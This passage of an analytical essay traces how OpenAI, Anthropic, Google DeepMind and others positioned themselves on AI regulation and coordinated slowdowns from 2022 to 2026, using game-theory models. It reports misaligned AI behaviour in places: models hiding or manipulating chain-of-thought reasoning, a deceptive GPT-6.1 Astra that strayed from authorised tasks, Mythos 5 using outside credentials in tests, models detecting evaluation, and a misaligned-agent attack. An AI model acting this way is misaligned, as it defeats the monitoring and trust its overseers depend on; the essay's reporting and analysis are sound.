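OpenAI had already tried to influence an actual law, the AI Act that the European Union was drafting. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials through freedom of information requests. The act put strict duties on "high risk" systems, including human oversight and traceability. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk.

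That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, although people might use the model in risky ways. It asked them to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its text or pictures for human work
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions
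- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI's paper influenced the text.

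OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, about models that were nowhere near AGI, which weakens the contrast between the two. Someone could also sincerely want licences for a model that might help to make a biological weapon and see no need for strict rules on using one to draft exam questions.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now made the better criticism that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. A lab in an assurance game should welcome such a minimum, since it already takes these measures and the law would make its rivals take them too. OpenAI could reply that the high-risk category demanded far more than its existing measures, but then it could have proposed a better minimum. An official who knew about the June meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".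 The September paper only partly answered this complaint, because it mostly asked for exemptions.

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

The companies also disagreed about who should be regulated most strictly. Altman told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall "on us" and on Google, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work. In Europe, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on the businesses that use AI for risky purposes, which are often much smaller than the companies that build it.

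### Altman's testimony in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed" prior approval process for AI. Altman said he thought it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports this as a rejection of any requirement for developers to vet their systems before release. That description goes further than Cruz's question, since a company can test its own model without waiting for permission. Cruz's wording also invited a hostile answer.

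Even so, Altman had changed his position. In 2023 he had proposed a system of prior approval, in which an agency would license projects and require models to pass tests before release. He now had doubts about much milder measures. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, needed to set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The three other witnesses, from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

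He accepted the need for "some guardrails", and when a senator asked about voluntary evaluations, he called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. But Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". A rule that never slowed labs down could improve safety in some ways, but it couldn't produce restraint near AGI.

One of his reasons was that European users often had to wait months for OpenAI's new products because of what he called a long process before release. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In 2023 he had already warned that a badly designed agency might slow American companies and let China move faster.

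The argument about China has some force in an assurance game. A law that binds only American labs makes them hold back while a Chinese rival races, which is their worst outcome. A leader could therefore oppose a national law and support an international one. In 2023 Altman had said that controls needed to have "global effect". If China was the main obstacle, he had a reason to press harder for an international agreement rather than settle for light regulation at home.

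The political climate had also changed. President Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority, and Cruz praised him for it at the hearing. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, includes a guess that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". This is speculation, but it explains the timing better than the technology does, because Altman had justified licences by the approach of AGI, and AGI was presumably two years closer.

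In September 2026 Altman sounded more favourable to government scrutiny. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". Under the framework for such reviews, officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Altman was speaking to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, so he had good reason to be polite. Because the review was voluntary, his praise doesn't show whether he would accept a government's refusal to allow a release.

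### Anthropic's path from disclosure to blocking releases

Amodei was cautious about regulation in 2024 and called for stricter rules as AI improved. He wrote two public letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls having "mixed feelings" about the bill. He feared that legislators would write detailed requirements before anyone knew what form the dangers would take.

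He said that Anthropic had seen this problem in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company sets its safety requirements in advance, the unimportant ones may take up 95% of its effort while some of the biggest risks are missed. A legislature can't rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. This is a reasonable argument against a rigid law, although being free to rewrite its policy also let Anthropic drop its pledge to pause.

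Anthropic backed disclosure laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) in 2025, and in Illinois (SB 315) in early 2026. Such laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but do not limit what they can build. Disclosure may help labs trust one another. Anthropic has had a public safety policy since 2023, so these laws probably added little to its work.

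By June 2026 Amodei thought that disclosure was no longer enough. He compared advanced AI to aircraft and proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent evaluators would have to test powerful models for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automation of AI research that could make the other three worse.

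The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside the essay, adds that fines should depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

These powers would mainly limit releases. A laboratory whose model failed the tests could apparently keep it and use it to help build the next one. Losing sales might slow the laboratory down. But a rich company that expected AGI to come from its internal research could obey the law and still race to build it. Altman's 2023 proposal was potentially stricter here because it mentioned licences for development. Amodei wrote that governments might need more aggressive measures, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

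He dealt with China differently from Altman. He wanted democracies to form a coalition with compatible safety rules, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. If a shortage of chips kept a Chinese laboratory behind, an American one would lose less by holding back alone, though it would have no more reason to trust its rival. A chip embargo would also help American companies win a race.

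Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on testing and on job losses, though Amodei's essay does not name a sum. Spending money is a stronger commitment than signing a list of principles. But a company might also spend heavily on a law that protected it from competitors, so the spending would indicate how much Anthropic wanted the law but not why.

### Hassabis on the prisoner's dilemma

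Hassabis came to a similar conclusion about government. In a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that nobody wanted a catastrophe but that the laboratories were in "a prisoners' dilemma". A company that takes longer to make a model safe falls behind one that just releases it, he argued, so "a defector has some advantage".

This seems to conflict with his statement at Davos in January that he would probably advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. Strictly speaking, a player in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if the others were willing to pause. He may have been using the term loosely, since a company that races against a careful rival also gets ahead in an assurance game. Or he may have meant both remarks exactly and had in mind an enforced pause.

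Hassabis told the audience that, ideally, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, even if it had arrived perhaps ten years later. As things stood, he thought "some form of government involvement" was part of the answer. He wanted regulation to be light and "fleet-footed", because a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly address the wrong problem. Amodei had raised the same concern about SB 1047. Hassabis added that even leading scientists would not agree on a short list of checks.

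Hassabis suggested that the leading laboratories should probably inform the regulator, since they see new developments first. That would help the regulator keep up, but it would also make it depend on the companies it was meant to restrain. Regulatory capture often begins this way. He said he had some ideas and would probably talk about them later in the year. At Stanford he did not say whether his regulator could stop a release, or whether he would want it to stop a Google release.

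### Why two kinds of company would want the same rule

A laboratory in an assurance game has a simple reason to want a law that binds everyone. In the first section's example, it needs to be at least 2/3 sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose a regulator fines any laboratory that races, and the fine is worth 1.5. Racing is then worth 1.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against another racer. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

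4p ≥ 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p)

This simplifies to p ≥ 1/6, so the lab can hold back even if it trusts its rival very little. With a fine of more than 2, it would not need to trust its rival at all, and the same would be true in the prisoner's dilemma.

A company that cares only about profit can gain from a law that appears to restrict it. In a hypothetical market, three established companies and some newcomers share 90 a year in profit. The newcomers take 18, leaving 24 for each established company. A licensing law would cost each established company 2 a year, but the newcomers could not afford to comply and would leave. The three established companies would then share the whole 90 and make 28 each after paying for their licences, 4 more than before.

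Both companies can therefore ask for the same law and give the same reason. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Amodei's proposal would attract such accusations, and the charge that he was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI, Altman said he saw both benefits and dangers. One benefit was that there were fewer developers to watch. A would-be monopolist might say that, but restraint is also easier with fewer parties, so even a preference for fewer competitors doesn't settle what his motive was.

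### Details that help to tell them apart

If the law in the market example exempted newcomers, they would stay in the market. Each established company would still pay 2 and would be left with 22 instead of 24. A company that wanted only protection from newcomers would therefore oppose the exemption. Altman and Anthropic both proposed lighter treatment for small developers, which is some evidence that such protection was not their only aim.

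| Detail of the rule | What a company seeking protection would prefer | Altman in 2023 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost? | Newcomers and weaker rivals | OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders | Large developers of the most powerful models |
| Could it stop the proposer? | No | Yes, by withdrawing a licence | Yes, by blocking a release |
| Who checks the models? | The company, or somebody it can influence | An agency and independent experts | Independent evaluators, under government standards |
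| When would it take effect? | After the proposer has secured its lead | As AI approaches AGI | Now, perhaps starting with a lighter version |

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual or other spending on AI research and development. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. A company afraid of start-ups would not choose this exemption, though it is a weakness in a safety law.

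Even with the exemption, the law could give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. If Anthropic already pays for most of the testing that the law would require and another big developer does not, the law would raise the rival's costs more than Anthropic's. A safety-minded company would want this too, because being careful would no longer put it at a disadvantage. Separating the two motives would require checking whether Anthropic also supports rules that would be expensive for itself. The best example in its proposal is the power to block releases, which a regulator could use against Anthropic's most profitable model.

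Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator. If developers could choose freely among several, they might favour a lenient one. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough funding, which would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

A company can also ask for a national law to override stricter local ones. Anthropic opposes overriding local laws unless the national law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed, and would let states keep regulating matters the national law didn't cover, such as child safety.

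On paper, both proposals look more like attempts to restrain the leading companies than to protect them. But a company risks little by asking for a strict law that is unlikely to pass, and Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond" anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic's position will be more informative if Congress comes close to passing such a law while the company has a valuable model waiting for approval. OpenAI faced a milder version of that situation in Europe, where it asked for lighter requirements.

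## After 2022: how the leaders answered proposals to slow down

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on slowing AI development. Its signatories, who included Musk but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover all the main developers and outsiders to be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

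Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada 13 days earlier and announced it that July. A pause would have barely held xAI back, because it had no large model to stop training, and would have given it six months to catch up. He may still have sincerely wanted a pause, since he had asked the governors in 2017 to make every team pause, but his signature doesn't show whether he would have paused if he had a leading model of his own.

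Altman complained in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the pause he was rejecting would have required little change to his plans at that point.

Hassabis told his biographer that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world needed to, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could make matters worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, he reasoned, a gifted programmer might have the power of a data centre at home, whereas in 2023 there were at least only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

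The objection about China and monitoring is reasonable, but it applies equally to Hassabis's own suggestion, in March 2022, that developers pause in the "gray zone" before AGI. His hardware objection concerns a ten-year pause, 20 times as long as the six months in the letter. If the computing power available for a given sum doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and 32-fold in ten years. Better hardware would also matter more near AGI, when a careless developer might need only a little more computing power to reach it.

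His objections were about whether a pause would work, not when to have one. Timing could still reconcile his two positions, since he could reasonably have thought that GPT-4 was far from the gray zone. But if a small group of developers who know each other can coordinate more easily, 2023 was a good time to start coordinating.

### The extinction statement and Davos

On 30 May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis said he had thought hard about it and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea, which he attributed to LeCun and others, that there was no risk at all.

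The signatories promised nothing about speed, but the statement made it less likely that any of the three privately doubted the danger. Such doubt had been a separate obstacle to restraint in 2017.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably back a pause if the other big companies did. On a panel with him there, Amodei said he would prefer the slower timetable that Hassabis expected for AGI. He thought this was impossible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

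These remarks fit an assurance game better than anything the leaders said before 2023. Amodei seemed to trust Hassabis and distrust China, and a laboratory that needs every rival to hold back can be no more confident than it is in the rival it trusts least. Suppose he was 95% sure that Google would hold back and 30% sure that the Chinese laboratories would. The chance that both would hold back was then under 29%, far below the 2/3 threshold in the first section's example. If a chip shortage kept the Chinese laboratories from competing, only Google would need to hold back, and the chance would be 95%. He did not discuss OpenAI, Meta or xAI, which would also have needed to hold back.

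### The staff statement of July 2026

By the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a way to slow all developers down. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following week, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

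Employees of the leading companies then published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

The website gives only the month, but Willison dates the statement to 28 July. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison).

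Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, as did Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now had his own company. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, also signed. Altman and Hassabis are not among the 20 names at the top of the website's list, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

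The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). He thought they wanted the option to pause, with support from a third party. The Decoder also describes a request for the ability to slow down, and notes that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

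Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer going slowly together but any company that slowed alone risked defeat. That description fits an assurance game just as well, in which each company would hold back if it knew the others would. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement hoping to create "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate, meaning that they all know this, know that the others know it, and so on. His reason makes most sense in an assurance game, because such knowledge would not change a company's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a company willing to hold back if others did needs to know that its rivals are also willing, and needs them to know that it is.

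### Pachocki calls for voluntary slowdowns

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The next day, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which governments, auditors or international bodies could then enforce.

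His main technical worry was that researchers were losing the ability to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI checks for bad intentions partly by monitoring the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Pachocki gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. That supervision can teach a model to hide things.
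- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Whether it did so would depend on its own confidence in safety, not on what rivals did. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after the Hugging Face attack, but Pachocki did not say how low its confidence would have to fall before it paused again.

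He also gave reasons to keep going, and thought the strongest was the need for smarter models to defend against other people's dangerous AI. OpenAI was concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, because he considered this the only way to stay at the frontier. But he did not think greatly accelerating this research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that people can steer AI progress and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement.

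OpenAI published figures on its self-improvement the same day. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

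Kahn found Pachocki's argument circular because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI was to build more powerful AI. A Chinese commentary, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (虎嗅网, 2026), argued more sharply that if someone says both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first can be put into practice.

The criticism is right about what happens without an agreement, but Pachocki wasn't contradicting himself. In both games from the first section, a player who expects rivals to race will race too, even though that player would prefer that nobody raced.

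### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two new worries. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

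His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
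3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wanted evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compared using a pause to study alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

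This is a better argument against the 2023 letter than Hassabis's hardware objection, though Amodei was writing more than three years later. Its weakness is that governments could have used an early pause to build the inspection system he found missing in 2026, without needing powerful models to study.

### How much time the American lead would buy

Amodei saw a limit to how much democracies could slow down AI development. He argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, projects in those countries would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk".

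Suppose American labs are nine months ahead of Chinese labs, and slow to half speed while the Chinese labs continue at full speed. The American labs lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 18 months. In that time they make progress that would have taken nine months at full speed, so they gain nine months by slowing down. If they stopped completely, the lead would last only nine months, but they would still gain nine months. The time they gain equals their lead, however sharply they slow down.

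The United States could therefore get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted only if it had a lead at least that long or China cooperated. Chip restrictions could lengthen the lead by slowing China down. The lead would also last longer if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, since an American slowdown would leave them less to copy.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release. The hardest was a "speed limit" on self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little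 strategic advantage.

That comparison is imperfect because a country that secretly ignores a speed limit on AI self-improvement might get far ahead before anyone notices, whereas secretly keeping a few extra missiles gains it little if its rival can still retaliate.

### The endorsements

Three other leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times.

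| Eastern time | Leader | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right." |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" |

Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls across the industry for a slowdown, which is wrong because Musk signed the 2023 letter. But he was starting a company then, whereas by 2026 he had a laboratory, SpaceXAI, with models and customers to lose.

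Berkowitz also concludes that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". Only Amodei had made a commitment that day, and it was to let in evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day five weeks earlier, so his approval did not commit Google. Berkowitz reports no statement from Pichai or Kavukcuoglu, who could have committed the company.

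The endorsements were still useful evidence of what the leaders wanted. Hassabis had now supported a slower pace in 2022, at Davos, and again in September 2026, and Musk had done so in 2017, 2023 and 2026. Altman's position had changed more. In 2025 he had told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous". All three now endorsed slowing down, but none said how much he would slow down if the others did too.

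### The objections

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Sacks's test would be too strict for a single company. A laboratory in an assurance game would refuse to slow down alone, so its refusal would not prove bad faith. But the test is fair here, because he challenged both companies just after their leaders had said in public that they wanted a slower pace. If each believed the other, they could have slowed down together, although Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories might then have overtaken them.

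Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. His objection holds even if Amodei was sincere. When everyone slows down equally, the company in front stays in front, so Anthropic had less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals did. Altman's and Musk's support is therefore more informative than it would be if their companies had been ahead.

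Chinese critics made the same argument about countries. The commentary on Pachocki called the slowdown an asymmetric brake, arguing that a country that is behind will never catch up by going slowly and that international standards would fix America's lead in law. Its author wanted China to keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to build. If Chinese leaders share this view, Amodei's third step will need to offer China something in return, such as access to chips, but he wanted to keep the chip restrictions.

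The American government was reluctant too. ABC News reported that Trump had pushed back and that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) warns that governments may also be too slow, since most institutions cannot keep up with AI.

### The antitrust suit

Nine days after the endorsements, the Associated Press reported on a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to the complaint, the agreement could harm paying subscribers, presumably because they would get weaker models.

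The plaintiffs accused the companies of agreeing to too much, though Sacks suspected that they had no agreement at all. American competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and rivals can share an opinion without making one. Public posts endorsing an essay are weak evidence of a deal, especially when one of them says the details still need work.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. In an assurance game, the most useful thing one leader could tell another is "We will slow down if you do." But saying this comes close to proposing the kind of agreement that competition law restricts, so company lawyers would have good reason to advise against it.

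In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement among rivals to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether such an agreement needs special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, had already called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. A broad exemption could let companies fix prices or divide up customers in the name of safety, though they would have less opportunity to do so under a narrow one covering training speed and safety tests, with a government official present.

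### Outside evaluators

Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six people from the nonprofit METR had employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

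METR now works inside both companies, so it could tell each one whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing trade secrets. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested this kind of monitoring. But evaluators can only check a limit on development speed once a company has adopted one, and neither company had adopted one when it gave them access.

Amodei reports that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* advocated similar steps across the industry, which is weaker than requiring them. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each measure could help people learn about dangerous behaviour sooner, without making anyone develop AI more slowly.

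### The autumn's models

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

This was a real commercial sacrifice, made when OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. A company that shelves a model can also keep using it for research or start training the next one sooner.

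Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, on 9 November. Both companies had then put stronger models on sale within two months of agreeing that they had to pace the frontier. These releases are compatible with Amodei's definition of pacing, which allows models to improve as long as safety keeps up.

By that standard the results were mixed. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. If a model becomes more capable while its alignment scores barely change, it is not obvious that safety is keeping up with capability. Both new models also showed more signs of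 suspecting that they were being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

The clearest slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

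Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company "undertook it proactively". Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January.

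Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause alone, Anthropic delayed one stage of one model for six weeks without other labs doing the same. As Bostrom pointed out at Asilomar, a company in the lead can slow down without falling behind. The delay is better evidence of caution than an endorsement would be, since it is hard to see what Anthropic would gain from losing six weeks if it only wanted to look careful. But it affected only that stage, and it came three weeks after Anthropic had released another model.

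Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which regulators could extend. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

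The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly a laboratory can get from one model to the next. Suppose this takes 90 days and cannot start until the wait is over.

| Time to build a successor | Wait | Full cycle | Reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14 days | 104 days | 13% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 150 days | 40% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 50% |
| 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 67% |

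The 14-day wait would therefore slow development only a little if each model took 90 days, but a great deal if automation cut that to a week. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the laboratory could keep using its previous model during the wait. Amodei similarly thought two weeks would be enough to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

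Hours after the essay appeared, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI jointly proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. Many readers were unimpressed. One commenter quoted by InfoQ accused both companies of wanting the federal government to protect them as monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China.

The main acts of 2026 look like this when sorted by their effect:

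| Act | Did it slow development? | Did it make development more visible? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face attack | Yes, for a matter of weeks | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It delayed a release; any effect on research is unclear | A little, by revealing failed tests |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| The White House sets up a hotline with China | No | Yes, for incidents |
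| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | Yes, by at least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Yes, slightly at present speeds | No |

### The dispute over how to measure progress

To limit the speed of AI progress, companies have to agree on how to measure it. On 22 November, InfoQ reports, Pachocki proposed that the industry use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ, to the words that actually come next. Its perplexity is

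(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has advantages over an exam. Once a model scores 100% on an exam, the exam can't measure further improvement, but perplexity can usually keep falling. Evaluators can also measure perplexity on newly written text that no company has trained on. Companies divide text into different units, so evaluators would have to convert the results to a common one, but that is straightforward.

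A limit on perplexity restricts how well a model predicts text, which is not what makes it dangerous. As several of Anthropic's founders had argued in 2022, overall performance is a poor guide to particular abilities. Training after pretraining can also make a model much better at using computers without improving its predictions, and may even make them worse. A company could therefore obey the limit during pretraining and race during later stages.

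By 8 December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed on how to measure this and on when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Each has a reason to prefer a measure that doesn't restrict its own strengths. A company that expects its gains to come from larger pretraining runs would lose more under a perplexity limit than one that relies on training after pretraining. The shared data could still help before they agree, because a company that can see its rival slowing down doesn't have to rely as much on trust to slow down too.
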